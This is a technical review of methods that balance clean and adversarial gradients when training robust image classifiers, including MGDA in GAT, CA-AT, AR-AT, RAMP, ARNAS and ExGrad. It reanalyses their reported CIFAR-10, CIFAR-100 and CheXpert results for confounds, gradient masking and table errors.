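MGDA is greedy in this sense too. Its update d is the vector that maximises

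(the smallest of d·g1, ..., d·gm) − ½‖d‖².

MGDA chooses the step that gives the largest immediate gain to the task that gains least, with a penalty for long steps. Equal weights follow the direction that lowers the summed loss fastest. Neither method accounts for later steps. Of the five methods, only GradVac has a rule for combining gradients that uses information from earlier steps, since its target is an average of past cosines. GradVac did worse than MGDA when the auxiliary task was Macro and better with the other two tasks.

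MGDA searches only over task weights at the current point, without exploring other regions of the loss landscape or comparing finished models. A sweep of fixed weights is less greedy overall because it compares finished models, even though each run uses plain gradient descent.

"Greedy" could instead mean that a method minimises a sum of losses rather than aiming for a Pareto-stationary point. This doesn't separate the methods either, because equal weights also lead to Pareto-stationary points. The results don't fit the distinction well. IMTL, which Ghamizi and colleagues don't list as greedy, came closest to MGDA with Macro, and equal weights had the best result with Jigsaw in the same table.

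### The penalty as a confound

GAT makes two changes at once, using MGDA and penalising ξ. With Macro, adding the penalty to MGDA lowered clean accuracy by 9.8 points and raised robust accuracy by 4.0 points. These changes are as large as many of the differences between schemes.

Ghamizi and colleagues do not state whether the other four schemes also used the penalty, so it is unclear which MGDA result can be fairly compared with those schemes.

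If the other methods were trained with the penalty, the fair MGDA result to compare them with is 73.70% clean accuracy and 48.38% robust accuracy. In that comparison, MGDA beats IMTL, PCGrad and GradVac on both measures, and it has lower clean accuracy but higher robust accuracy than equal weights.

If the others trained without it, the fair MGDA result to compare with theirs is 83.47 / 44.34. MGDA then beats both versions of equal weights on both measures, by 0.5 and 12.2 points against the "Mądry" run and by about 6 points each against the "Goodfellow" run. But it is less robust than IMTL by 3.9 points and than PCGrad by 0.4. MGDA does not beat all four alternatives on both measures in either case.

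Even if every scheme used the same penalty, the comparison would be confounded, because each scheme also sets the penalty's strength when the penalty is added as another loss. Equal weighting gives the penalty the same weight as every other loss, while MGDA changes its weight at every step. PCGrad can project the other gradients away from the penalty's gradient, or project the penalty's gradient away from theirs. Removing the penalty from every scheme would isolate the effect of the weighting.

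The most promising result for adding a task came from the MGDA run without the penalty, which improved on single-task training by 9.0 points of clean accuracy and 5.3 points of robust accuracy. Crediting MGDA with that gain would require a comparison with an equal-weights run that is also known to have had no penalty.

### Untuned settings and missing seeds

Ghamizi and colleagues ran all the weighting schemes with default settings and suggest tuning them for adversarial training as future work. They used an initial learning rate of 0.1 and do not describe a separate search for each scheme.

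Using the same learning rate for every scheme can make the comparison unfair, because their updates differ in length. If the four task losses have perpendicular gradients of length 1, their sum has length 2, but MGDA's shortest combination has length 0.5. Training on the plain sum then takes steps four times as long as MGDA's at the same learning rate, so the best rate for one method could easily be wrong for the other.

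Only MGDA has a reported spread, taken over three runs. With Macro, its standard deviation was 0.51 points for clean accuracy and 0.11 for robust accuracy. Without a spread for IMTL, MGDA's 0.17-point lead over it in robust accuracy may not be real. MGDA's 10-point lead over equal weights is far too large to be seed noise of this size, but tuning could still change it.

Results with less training data suggest that the runs vary more than these standard deviations indicate. Ghamizi and colleagues trained GAT on 10%, 25% and 50% of CIFAR-10. Without an auxiliary task, robust accuracy rose with the amount of data, from 12.46% to 24.56%, 33.69% and finally 39.09% on the full set. With Rotation and MGDA, the corresponding figures were 39.20%, 47.75%, 16.63% and 36.13%. Clean accuracy was also erratic, peaking at 78.19% with half the data and falling to 56.51% with all of it. More data should not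 make a model this much worse, so some runs probably settled at very different balances between clean and robust accuracy. A few repeats of a single configuration would not reveal this.

### Recomputing the hypervolumes

As further evidence for MGDA, Ghamizi and colleagues report one hypervolume for each scheme except equal weights, the most important baseline, and treat lower values as better. They do not specify the reference point or which results form each Pareto front.

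The areas in the table are newly calculated from the accuracies in their comparison. The reference point is zero for both accuracies, so larger areas are better. The third column includes only the Macro result, and the last includes all three auxiliary tasks. The row for equal weights uses the "Goodfellow" results.

| Scheme | Published value | Area, Macro only | Area, three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
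| MGDA | 0.4442 | 0.357 | 0.357 |
| IMTL | 0.4534 | 0.336 | 0.336 |
| Equal weights | not given | 0.296 | 0.309 |
| PCGrad | 0.4679 | 0.285 | 0.285 |
| GradVac | 0.4497 | 0.228 | 0.255 |

MGDA ranks first in both calculations, which agrees with the published claim, but the rest of the ranking differs from the published one. If lower is better, GradVac is second in the published table but last here. If higher is better, the published table puts PCGrad first and MGDA last.

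Pymoo, the software library they used, expects quantities to minimise, such as errors. If it were given accuracies instead, a better single result would get a smaller area, which may explain the unusual direction. But with a reference point of 1 for both accuracies, this mistake would give MGDA 0.376 over the three tasks, which does not match the published values either.

MGDA's lead over equal weights also depends on the reference point. For a user who needs at least 73% clean accuracy, a reference point of 73% clean and zero robust accuracy gives MGDA an area of 0.003 and equal weights 0.017, because equal weights exceed the clean accuracy requirement by more. The choice of reference point cannot reverse MGDA's lead over IMTL, PCGrad and GradVac with Macro, because MGDA had higher values on both measures.

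With the "Mądry" result, the Macro area for equal weights falls to 0.267. MGDA has an area of 0.370 without the penalty, slightly more than with it, so the penalty did not help by this measure.

### Why Jigsaw and Rotation did so badly

Jigsaw and Rotation lowered both clean and robust accuracy under MGDA, but rotation has made classifiers more robust in other work. In *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019) added a head that predicts an image's rotation and gave its loss a fixed weight of 0.5 instead of using a weighting scheme. Robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 rose from 44.8% to 50.4%, while clean accuracy fell slightly, from 84.2% to 83.5%.

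The difference is probably in GAT's first step, which transforms the whole batch. The network then learns to classify rotated or scrambled images and trains on upright ones only when the random rotation is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues classify the upright images and rotate them only for the auxiliary loss.

Kucer, Oyen and Kenyon (2021), in *On visual self-supervision and its effect on model robustness*, tested both arrangements on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with attacks at 8/255.

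| Training | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| No auxiliary task | 85.46 | 44.69 |
| Whole batch rotated | 74.90 | 36.60 |
| Separate rotated copy, not attacked | 86.59 | 44.51 |
| Separate copy, attacks target classification | 86.24 | 45.77 |
| Separate copy, attacks target both tasks | 84.61 | 48.11 |

Rotating the whole batch lowered clean accuracy by 10.6 points and robust accuracy by 8.1 points. Rotating a separate copy instead avoided most or all of this loss. GAT's Rotation results fit this explanation, since even under ordinary training every scheme reached only about 70% clean accuracy with Rotation, compared with about 93% with Macro.

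Jigsaw is harder to explain this way. Under ordinary training, equal weights, PCGrad and GradVac all reached about 89% clean accuracy with it, so scrambling alone does not ruin the classifier. IMTL reached 61.46% and MGDA only 41.65%. Both schemes give more weight to tasks with small gradients, so they may have given the ten-class task too little weight relative to the puzzle. Liu, Liu and colleagues saw a similar drop when they added MGDA to a CIFAR-10 classifier with two auxiliary tasks.

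Kucer and colleagues found that a larger weight on the auxiliary loss hurt robust accuracy more when the test budget exceeded the training budget. MGDA does not account for this effect when it sets the weight.

The results in the table above also differ from GAT's on which tasks to attack. In GAT, attacking the Rotation task along with the ten-class task lowered robust accuracy, while Kucer and colleagues got their most robust model by attacking both tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues also attacked both, and found this optional because most of the gain came from the rotation loss itself. The drop in GAT may therefore depend on its use of one transformed batch for both tasks.

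Some other tasks that leave the images unchanged gave better results. With GAT, reconstructing the image gave 85.11 / 42.23 and predicting a summary of its edge directions gave 83.39 / 44.59, both better than single-task training on both measures. But depth estimation, which also leaves the image unchanged, gave 43.12 / 0.50.

Combining auxiliary tasks produced equally uneven results. Macro and Rotation together gave 56.21% robust accuracy, the highest figure in the paper. Macro and Jigsaw together gave 16.13%, and all three gave 28.24%. Ghamizi and colleagues list no clean accuracy or AutoAttack result for the 56.21% model, so its practical value is unclear.

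### Results under AutoAttack

Ghamizi and colleagues tested GAT and single-task training with AutoAttack, but list no AutoAttack results for equal weights, IMTL, PCGrad or GradVac. They therefore rank the schemes by PGD-10 results only. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for models trained with MGDA. WideResNet-28-10 is a larger network.

| Network and attack | No auxiliary task | Macro | Jigsaw | Rotation |
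|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, PGD-10 | 39.09 | 48.38 | 32.95 | 36.13 |
| ResNet-50, Auto-PGD | 40.00 | 40.90 | 23.00 | 21.00 |
| ResNet-50, FAB | 61.90 | 63.40 | 34.30 | 56.10 |
| ResNet-50, AutoAttack | 27.01 | 32.54 | 29.63 | 13.82 |
| WideResNet-28-10, PGD-10 | 42.52 | 46.60 | 32.75 | 41.06 |
| WideResNet-28-10, AutoAttack | 36.29 | 34.44 | 15.99 | 25.72 |

On ResNet-50, Macro's advantage over single-task training shrank from 9.3 points under PGD-10 to 5.5 under AutoAttack, and to 0.9 under Auto-PGD alone. On WideResNet-28-10, Macro was 4.1 points ahead under PGD-10 but 1.9 points behind under AutoAttack. MGDA's lead of about 10 points over equal weights with Macro, given in the appendix, was measured under PGD-10, so a different attack could remove much of it.

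The large gaps between attacks also suggest gradient masking. The Macro model's accuracy was 15.8 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-10, and the Rotation model's was 22.3 points lower. Under FAB, the Macro model's accuracy was 63.40%, almost twice its accuracy under AutoAttack. When Croce and Hein tested a network by Mądry and colleagues, its accuracy under the two attacks differed by less than a point. The single-task baseline also has large gaps.

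The Jigsaw model scored 29.63% under AutoAttack but 23.00% under Auto-PGD. Auto-PGD is part of AutoAttack, so the AutoAttack score cannot be higher on the same images. At least one figure must be wrong or come from a different test, so Jigsaw's apparent advantage over single-task training under AutoAttack is unreliable.

Ghamizi and colleagues also list AutoAttack results for WideResNet-70-16, a much larger network, but all four are identical to those for WideResNet-28-10, almost certainly because of a copying error. Macro's lead was 0.6 points on STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes, and 0.7 points with a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training data. The only sizeable advantage Macro kept under AutoAttack was the 5.5-point gain on the full CIFAR-10 set.

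### A weak starting point

GAT's baselines are far less robust than comparable published models. The table compares GAT's results under PGD-10 with RobustBench entries under AutoAttack, a stronger test. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Training method | In the GAT paper, PGD-10 | RobustBench, AutoAttack | RobustBench network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 74.49 / 39.09 | 87.03 / 49.25 | ResNet-50 |
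| Self-supervised pre-training | 86.64 / 27.30 | 86.04 / 51.56 | three ResNet-50s |
| Extra unlabelled images | 80.30 / 21.98 | 89.69 / 59.53 | WideResNet-28-10 |
| TRADES | 60.73 / 42.76 | 84.92 / 53.08 | WideResNet-34-10 |
| Fast adversarial training | 78.18 / 26.56 | 83.34 / 43.21 | PreActResNet-18 |

Larger networks and different training data explain some but not all of these gaps. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 2019 beats GAT's Macro model by 13.3 points of clean accuracy and 16.7 points under AutoAttack. The PreActResNet-18 is smaller than GAT's network but much more robust. Extra unlabelled images, which helped in the original work, almost halved robust accuracy in GAT's setup.

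Some of these baselines are not the methods they are named after. The figures for TRADES and fast adversarial training match runs with Macro and equal weights. The figures for Hendrycks and colleagues' method, 75.20 / 36.50, match a GAT run with Macro and attacks on both tasks. Their own paper reports 83.5 / 50.4 with rotation, on a different network and under 20-step PGD. GAT's claimed lead over that method therefore does not show that it beats the published version.

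When the baseline is this weak, a weighting scheme can help by correcting a fault in the training setup, such as an unsuitable learning rate, but may add nothing to a well-trained model. The WideResNet results are consistent with this. The single-task WideResNet baseline was 9.3 points more robust under AutoAttack than the ResNet-50 baseline, and Macro made the WideResNet results slightly worse.

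### Chest X-rays

Ghamizi and colleagues also applied GAT to CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, with a budget of 4/255. They measured AUC, for which 50% is chance. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, adding the patient's gender as an auxiliary task raised AUC under attack from 50.00% to 83.00%. For edema, or fluid in the lungs, the same auxiliary task lowered it from 55.69% to 31.46%, and Jigsaw worked best, at 70.47%. They tested six auxiliary tasks for each of three diseases, and AUC under attack improved in 12 of the 18 cases.

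The single-task models had barely learned to make the diagnoses, with AUCs of only 52% to 59% on clean images. For edema, the single-task model did better under attack than on clean images, which suggests that the attack was not working properly. There is no comparison of weighting schemes on these images, so the gains can't be attributed to MGDA.

### Later work

No replication of the five-scheme comparison seems to have appeared by late 2026. *From Dual Tracking to Clipping* (2026) provides the closest later evidence. It presents methods for training on several objectives when the test data may differ from the training data. On images of two or three overlapping digits, these methods produced more robust models than existing MGDA solvers did.

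That experiment used no adversarial training. Its attack, FGSM, takes a single gradient step, so it is weaker than PGD-10. The result shows that MGDA alone does not make a network robust, but it does not show whether MGDA beats fixed weights when training includes perturbed images.

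## Combining the clean and adversarial gradients of one task

Without an auxiliary task like the one GAT adds, a classifier has only its clean and adversarial losses, which a single fixed weight can balance. Methods that adjust the balance during training therefore have to outperform the best fixed weight found in a short sweep.

### Fixed weights and TRADES

With fixed weights, the training loss is

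λ · adversarial loss + (1 − λ) · clean loss,

where λ = 0.5 gives equal weights and λ = 1 gives purely adversarial training.

TRADES is also a fixed-weight method, but it replaces the adversarial loss with a penalty for changing the prediction under attack:

clean loss + β · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) ).

Here f(x) and f(x′) are the predicted class probabilities for the clean and the perturbed image, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose a network gives the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.8 on the clean image and 0.6 on the perturbed one. The clean loss is 0.22 and the divergence is 0.09, so with β = 6 the penalty adds 0.55 to the loss. The penalty doesn't use the label, so an image with the same wrong prediction before and after the attack adds nothing to it.

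*ExGrad* includes a small sweep of β on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using WideResNet-28-4 and three seeds per setting. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial images only | 83.00 | 53.41 | 49.12 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 84.94 | 50.23 | 47.51 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.21 | 52.33 | 49.53 |
| TRADES, β = 9 | 82.40 | 53.12 | 49.88 |

Raising β in TRADES lowers clean accuracy and increases robustness, as a task weight should. Under AutoAttack, β = 6 gives slightly better average results than purely adversarial training on both measures. Under PGD-20, purely adversarial training looks more robust than every TRADES setting, so the ranking of the baselines depends on the attack.

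### How CA-AT measures conflict

CA-AT, short for conflict-aware adversarial training, adjusts the balance at every step. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, argue that weighted sums give a poor trade-off because the clean gradient gc and the adversarial gradient ga conflict. They measure this with

μ = ‖gc‖ · ‖ga‖ · (1 − cos φ),

where φ is the angle between the gradients. For the earlier pair (4, 0) and (−1, 1), μ is 9.7. But two gradients of length 10 with a cosine of 0.9 have a μ of 10, although they point in nearly the same direction. A high μ can therefore simply mean that both gradients are long.

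Xue and colleagues also derive an upper bound on μ. To first order, perturbing the input by ε changes the parameter gradient from gc to gc + Hε, where the matrix H describes how the gradient responds to changes in the input. Some algebra then gives

μ = ½ ( ‖Hε‖² − (‖gc‖ − ‖ga‖)² ) ≤ ½ · h · ‖ε‖²,

where h is the largest eigenvalue of HᵀH. For an L2 attack with budget δ, the bound grows with δ². For a per-pixel budget they state that it grows with d²δ², where d is the number of pixel values. This is looser than necessary, because the squares of d numbers no larger than δ add up to at most dδ². On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, dδ² is about 3 and d²δ² is about 9,300.

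The bound is only an upper limit, and h changes when the network trains on stronger attacks, so the bound does not show that conflict must grow with the budget. The same approximation implies that the two gradients become identical as the budget approaches zero, so they should mostly agree when the budget is small.

In a 2024 version of their paper, Xue, Wang and colleagues test the bound on a linear classifier that separates handwritten ones from twos. The worst perturbation for this classifier has an exact formula, so weak attacks can't distort the result. As the budget rose from 0.05 to 0.3, μ grew almost quadratically, and both clean and robust accuracy fell. They infer that conflict harms both. But the classifier's losses are convex, so sweeping fixed weights can reach the whole Pareto front between the training losses, however large μ is. The accuracies probably fell because a larger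 budget makes the problem harder.

### How CA-AT changes the update

CA-AT compares the cosine between the clean gradient gc and the adversarial gradient ga with a fixed target γ, usually 0.8 or 0.9. If the cosine is at or below γ, CA-AT applies GradVac's rotation to ga alone, adding enough of gc to raise the cosine to γ. If the cosine is above γ, CA-AT drops ga and follows gc alone.

The table shows the weight this gives to the clean gradient when both gradients have the same length and γ is 0.8. The weights are scaled to add up to 1.

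| Cosine between the gradients | Weight on the clean gradient |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 0.79 | 0.03 |
| 0.81 | 1.00 |

As the cosine rises past the target, the update jumps from almost purely adversarial to purely clean. Mini-batch noise could easily move the cosine across the target. Xue and colleagues justify the switch by giving clean accuracy priority when conflict is mild, but they don't report how often the switch happens.

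CA-AT can raise the adversarial loss when the clean and adversarial gradients conflict strongly. With γ = 0.8, this happens whenever the angle between them exceeds 127 degrees. For example, if the adversarial gradient ga is (4, 0) and the clean gradient gc is (−1, 1), the update is (−0.67, 4.67). With a step size of 0.1, the clean loss falls by 0.53 and the adversarial loss rises by 0.27.

When the gradients are exactly opposed (a cosine of −1), the CA-AT formula adds a multiple of gc that cancels ga completely, whatever their lengths. The formula therefore doesn't support Xue and colleagues' claim that CA-AT avoids getting stuck in this case, where equal weights can produce a zero update.

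### Why CA-AT's robustness is doubtful

In the main results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CA-AT with γ = 0.8 reached 86.59% clean accuracy, compared with 82.39% for equal weights. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent at the training budget and at four times that budget.

| Attack | CA-AT, 8/255 | Equal weights, 8/255 | CA-AT, 32/255 | Equal weights, 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.49 | 51.90 | 70.66 | 37.90 |
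| PGD | 74.42 | 47.03 | 70.33 | 38.77 |
| Auto-PGD | 63.01 | 39.96 | 44.55 | 15.89 |
| Targeted FAB | 68.61 | 65.38 | 40.44 | 45.07 |

Quadrupling the budget lowered CA-AT's accuracy under PGD by only 4.1 points. The training attack took ten steps of 2/255. If the test attack used the same steps, it could move a pixel value by at most 20/255 from its starting point, which could help explain the small drop. But this limit cannot explain the FGSM result if FGSM used the whole budget in its one step. At 8/255, where the limit doesn't matter, accuracy was still 11 points lower under Auto-PGD than under PGD. Both results are signs of gradient masking.

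CA-AT loses most of its advantage under targeted attacks, which push an image towards a chosen wrong class. Under an L2 version of Auto-PGD with a budget of 0.5, CA-AT scored 67.00% and equal weights 52.22%. Under the targeted version, the scores were 53.56% and 53.27%, and they stayed within two points at larger budgets. The equal-weights figures for the targeted attack also appear elsewhere in the paper as FGSM results on a ResNet-34, so one set must be a copying error. The two methods are also nearly tied on the ResNet-34 under the targeted attack.

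CA-AT's accuracy fell to 35.17% under AutoAttack, 39 points below its accuracy under PGD. With γ = 0.9, clean accuracy rose to 90.09% and accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 24.72%. Raising γ therefore shifts the balance towards clean accuracy, much as lowering λ would. Xue and colleagues don't report the accuracy of equal weights under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. That accuracy should be no higher than the 39.96% under Auto-PGD, so equal weights could be somewhat more robust than CA-AT, or less robust.

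They also tested Square, an attack that uses no gradients, to rule out gradient masking. CA-AT scored 73.44% and equal weights 68.08%, but a network with no adversarial training scored 70.30%. Because the test ranked this network above the one adversarially trained with equal weights, it is too weak to rule out masking.

The experiments include a sweep of five values of λ, and most CA-AT models lie beyond its front. However, both methods used the same learning rate even though their step lengths differ. For perpendicular gradients of equal length, CA-AT's update with γ = 0.8 is 2.4 times as long as the average gradient. The CIFAR-100 results, whose fronts include AutoAttack, are better evidence. Xue and colleagues report that CA-AT still did better on CIFAR-100, though by less than on CIFAR-10. They recommend it mainly for fine-tuning small added modules in large pretrained networks, where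 computing two separate gradients takes fewer resources.

### AR-AT and the conflict with an invariance penalty

In AR-AT, the conflict is between classification and a penalty that makes the network's internal features similar for clean and perturbed images. Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, began with a plain version that adds this penalty to the clean and adversarial losses. The cosine between the penalty and classification gradients stayed near zero, and the two had opposite signs for more than 40% of parameters. The share was about half across a range of batch sizes, so noise is not the whole cause. But unrelated gradients would also have opposite signs on about half of their entries, so these figures do not show that the two objectives oppose each other.

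The penalty moves the perturbed image's features towards the clean ones, which removes the effect of the attack. It also moves the clean features towards the perturbed ones, which can make clean images harder to classify. When Waseda and colleagues trained with each half of the penalty alone, only the half that moves the clean features caused strong conflict. AR-AT removes that half with a stop-gradient, which treats the clean features as constants when computing the penalty's gradient. If a clean feature is 2 and its perturbed version is 1, the full penalty moves both towards 1.5, while the stop-gradient version moves only the perturbed feature, towards 2.

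AR-AT's other main change is to use separate batch normalization layers for clean and perturbed images during training, while sharing all other weights. Batch normalization rescales each feature using its mean and variance over the batch. Clean and perturbed images have different statistics, so statistics computed over both may suit neither. At test time, AR-AT uses the layers for perturbed images on every input.

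The table shows how each change affects clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, both in per cent, and the average cosine between the penalty's gradient and the classification gradient.

| Version | ResNet-18 | Cosine | WideResNet-34-10 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain penalty | 82.93 / 46.50 | 0.06 | 86.25 / 41.17 | 0.03 |
| Stop-gradient | 82.47 / 45.21 | 0.68 | 86.60 / 42.04 | 0.31 |
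| Separate normalization | 84.35 / 47.96 | 0.14 | 87.13 / 47.31 | 0.01 |
| Both | 85.51 / 49.30 | 0.59 | 88.27 / 47.98 | 0.23 |

On the ResNet-18, the stop-gradient alone raised the cosine from 0.06 to 0.68, yet both accuracies fell. Separate normalization barely changed the cosine but improved both accuracies on both networks. Reducing conflict was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary to improve the model. Waseda and colleagues argue that the stop-gradient lowers accuracy because it also weakens the penalty, which lets the clean and perturbed features drift further apart and makes shared normalization work less well.

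Once the normalization layers were separate, the stop-gradient raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 by about 5 points on both networks and left robust accuracy almost unchanged.

Normalization can have a large effect on accuracy. A trained AR-AT network scored 87.93% on clean images and 52.13% under PGD-20. Switching to the normalization layers for clean images, with every other weight unchanged, raised clean accuracy to 92.84% but cut accuracy under PGD-20 to 1.98%.

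The full method also adds a small network that predicts the clean features from the perturbed ones, and applies the penalty at several layers. On a ResNet-18, it reached 87.82% clean accuracy and 49.02% under AutoAttack, compared with 81.25% and 48.54% for TRADES at its default setting. On WideResNet-34-10, AR-AT's clean accuracy was 6.6 points higher than that of TRADES, but its robust accuracy was 1.0 point lower. Averaging AR-AT's weights over training raised its robust accuracy on that network from 50.77% to 54.03%, but Waseda and colleagues did not average the weights for TRADES.

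They also applied both changes to TRADES, along with an adversarial classification loss. Clean accuracy on the ResNet-18 rose from 81.25% to 85.62%, while accuracy under AutoAttack stayed at about 48.5%. The β sweep above suggests that reweighting alone would give a worse trade-off. Because AR-AT depends on batch normalization, it may not work for transformers, which normally use a different kind of normalization.

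### RAMP's projection of clean updates

Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, combine clean and adversarial training once per epoch instead of at every step. RAMP is mainly a method for defending against several kinds of attack, but they also tested this part of it against a single kind. Each epoch has four steps:

1. Train one copy of the network for an epoch on clean images and another on perturbed images, starting from the same weights.
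2. For each layer, compute the change in weights that each copy has undergone, and the cosine between the two changes.
3. Multiply the clean change by the cosine, or discard it if the cosine is not positive.
4. Add half of the remaining clean change and half of the adversarial change to the original weights.

Suppose the clean change in one layer is (3, 0) and the adversarial change is (1, 1). Their cosine is 0.71, so RAMP scales the clean change down to (2.1, 0) and moves the layer by about (1.6, 0.5). If the changes in another layer are (−1, 1) and (4, 0), they conflict, so RAMP drops the clean change and moves the layer by (2, 0). When the changes conflict, RAMP therefore gives priority to robustness, whereas CA-AT turns the update towards the clean gradient.

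On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, this raised clean accuracy from 84.2% to 84.5% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.4% to 48.3%. Forty epochs of clean training beforehand raised clean accuracy to 84.9% without changing robust accuracy. The extra clean epoch took 6 seconds, the adversarial epoch 78 seconds, and the projection 0.04 seconds.

The gains are small, and Jiang and Singh report no spread for them. In their experiments with several attacks, standard deviations for similar networks were often 0.3 to 0.5 points. They also argue theoretically that the combined update is closer to the ideal adversarial update than the update from ordinary adversarial training. But the rule in their proof scales the kept part by the length of the adversarial change, while the training rule they describe scales it by the length of the clean change.

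Without the cosine, RAMP would average the weights of the two copies. Averaging weights can itself improve robustness, as it did for AR-AT, so a comparison with a plain average would help show whether the projection matters.

### MGDA in architecture search

MGDA can also help choose the design of a network. *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search* (Ou, Feng and Sun, 2024) presents ARNAS, which starts with a network that mixes several candidate operations at each connection. Adjustable architecture parameters set the strength of each operation. During the search, ordinary gradient descent trains the network's weights on the adversarial loss, while MGDA updates the architecture parameters using the clean loss and 0.1 times the adversarial loss. ARNAS then keeps the strongest operations and trains the resulting network from scratch with ordinary adversarial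 training, so MGDA never combines gradients on the final classifier's weights.

Compared with a search that used a fixed coefficient, MGDA raised the final network's clean accuracy from 85.04% to 85.92%, and Ou and colleagues report that robust accuracy rose too. But multiplying the adversarial loss by 0.1 reduces its influence in a fixed sum and increases it in MGDA, which favours short gradients. If the original gradients are perpendicular and equally long, a fixed sum with this factor follows the clean gradient ten times as strongly as the adversarial one, while MGDA does the reverse. If both searches used 0.1, a different fixed coefficient might have matched MGDA's accuracy.

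The layout of the network mattered more. Ou and colleagues allowed the last third of the network to use different operations from the rest and kept it narrower than usual. Replacing the conventional layout with this one raised the clean accuracy of the network the search produced from 83.16% to 85.92%, and accuracy under PGD-20 from 51.82% to 55.87%.

The final ARNAS network scored 52.66% under AutoAttack. NADAR, the next most robust design tested, scored 50.44% and had slightly higher clean accuracy. ARNAS needs 1.27 billion operations per image and NADAR needs 0.70 billion, so some of the gain may come from extra computation. ABanditNAS-10, another design in the comparison, shows the same warning signs as CA-AT, with the highest clean accuracy (90.64%) and a score of 50.51% under PGD-20 but only 16.03% under AutoAttack.

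### ExGrad and negative weights on the clean gradient

ExGrad combines the clean and adversarial gradients with a third from adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), and it can subtract the clean gradient instead of adding it. AWP first shifts the network's weights slightly to raise the adversarial loss, computes the gradient at the shifted weights, and applies it to the original weights. This favours solutions where small changes to the weights raise the adversarial loss only a little.

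For each mini-batch, ExGrad takes a small trial step along each of the three gradients and measures how the margins on the perturbed images change. An image's margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest wrong score. After undoing the trial steps, ExGrad chooses coefficients that should give the best margins, with most emphasis on images that the network misclassifies or barely gets right. The coefficients must satisfy

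b_clean + b_adv + b_AWP = 1 and b_clean² + b_adv² + b_AWP² ≤ R².

The coefficients may be negative, so the update can lie outside the convex hull of the gradients, unlike MGDA's. Suppose the clean gradient is (1, 0) and the adversarial gradient is (1.5, 1). MGDA uses the clean gradient alone because it is the shortest vector in the hull. CA-AT with γ = 0.8 also uses it alone, because the cosine between the two gradients, 0.83, exceeds γ. Coefficients of −0.3 for the clean gradient and 1.3 for the adversarial one would give (1.65, 1.3). A small step against this vector lowers the clean loss despite the negative coefficient, because the adversarial gradient has a large component in the clean direction.

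This also happens in training. At R = 0.8, the clean coefficient was negative for 58% of mini-batches in the first epoch, and the share quickly approached 100%. Over the last 50 epochs, however, the complete update never pointed against the clean gradient at R = 0.8, though it did for 0.9% of mini-batches at R = 1.0 and 22% at R = 1.2.

The user's choice of R largely determines the size of the negative coefficient. At R = 1, the constraints keep the coefficient at or above −0.33, and it averaged −0.326 at the selected checkpoints, so the solver subtracts nearly as much of the clean gradient as the constraints allow.

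The table compares ExGrad with AWP alone on WideResNet-28-4. It gives accuracy in per cent on clean images, under PGD-20 and under AutoAttack.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AWP | 82.62 / 56.48 / 51.07 | 53.96 / 31.28 / 25.78 |
| ExGrad, R = 0.8 | 83.75 / 56.51 / 51.25 | 57.80 / 32.71 / 27.53 |
| ExGrad, R = 1.0 | 81.19 / 58.95 / 50.71 | 54.32 / 32.99 / 27.63 |
| ExGrad, R = 1.2 | 79.77 / 59.23 / 49.96 | 50.70 / 32.49 / 26.77 |

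On CIFAR-10, R = 0.8 improved clean accuracy by 1.1 points over AWP, but its 0.2-point gain under AutoAttack is within the variation between seeds. Raising R from 0.8 to 1.2 lowered clean accuracy by 4.0 points. Accuracy rose by 2.7 points under PGD-20 but fell by 1.3 under AutoAttack, so stronger subtraction mainly helped against the weaker attack. Selecting the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy on the test set may have added to this effect.

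The strongest result is on CIFAR-100, with gains of 3.8 points on clean images and 1.8 under AutoAttack at R = 0.8. On ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes, the same setting gave 0.6 points more accuracy under AutoAttack than purely adversarial training, but 2.3 points less on clean images. ExGrad takes 1.45 times as long per epoch as AWP.

Further experiments on CIFAR-10 at R = 1 fixed the clean coefficient and let the solver choose the other two. Lowering the clean coefficient from 0.1 to −0.2 raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 55.53% to 57.40% and lowered clean accuracy from 84.91% to 81.17%. Robustness kept rising as the coefficient fell below zero, so subtracting the clean gradient improved robustness more than leaving it out did. *ExGrad* gives no AutoAttack results for these runs.

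The AWP gradient was essential. With only the clean and adversarial gradients, the solver reached 83.38% clean accuracy and 53.37% accuracy under PGD-20, almost the same as the 83.00% and 53.41% from purely adversarial training. Rebalancing those two gradients at every step, even with negative weights allowed, gave no measurable improvement.

### Whether ExGrad and CA-AT can both be right

CA-AT adds the clean gradient to the adversarial one, while ExGrad usually subtracts it. Their different aims explain part of this contradiction. CA-AT prioritizes clean accuracy, while ExGrad's coefficients are chosen to improve margins on perturbed images. A larger γ in CA-AT raises clean accuracy but lowers robustness under AutoAttack, and a more negative coefficient in ExGrad raises robustness under PGD but lowers clean accuracy. Both observations are consistent with an ordinary trade-off between the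 two losses.

Comparing the signs of the coefficients also exaggerates the difference between ExGrad and CA-AT. At moderate values of R, ExGrad's complete update almost always lowers the clean loss to first order, as CA-AT's does. ExGrad also uses a third gradient, so its clean coefficient is not directly comparable with CA-AT's.

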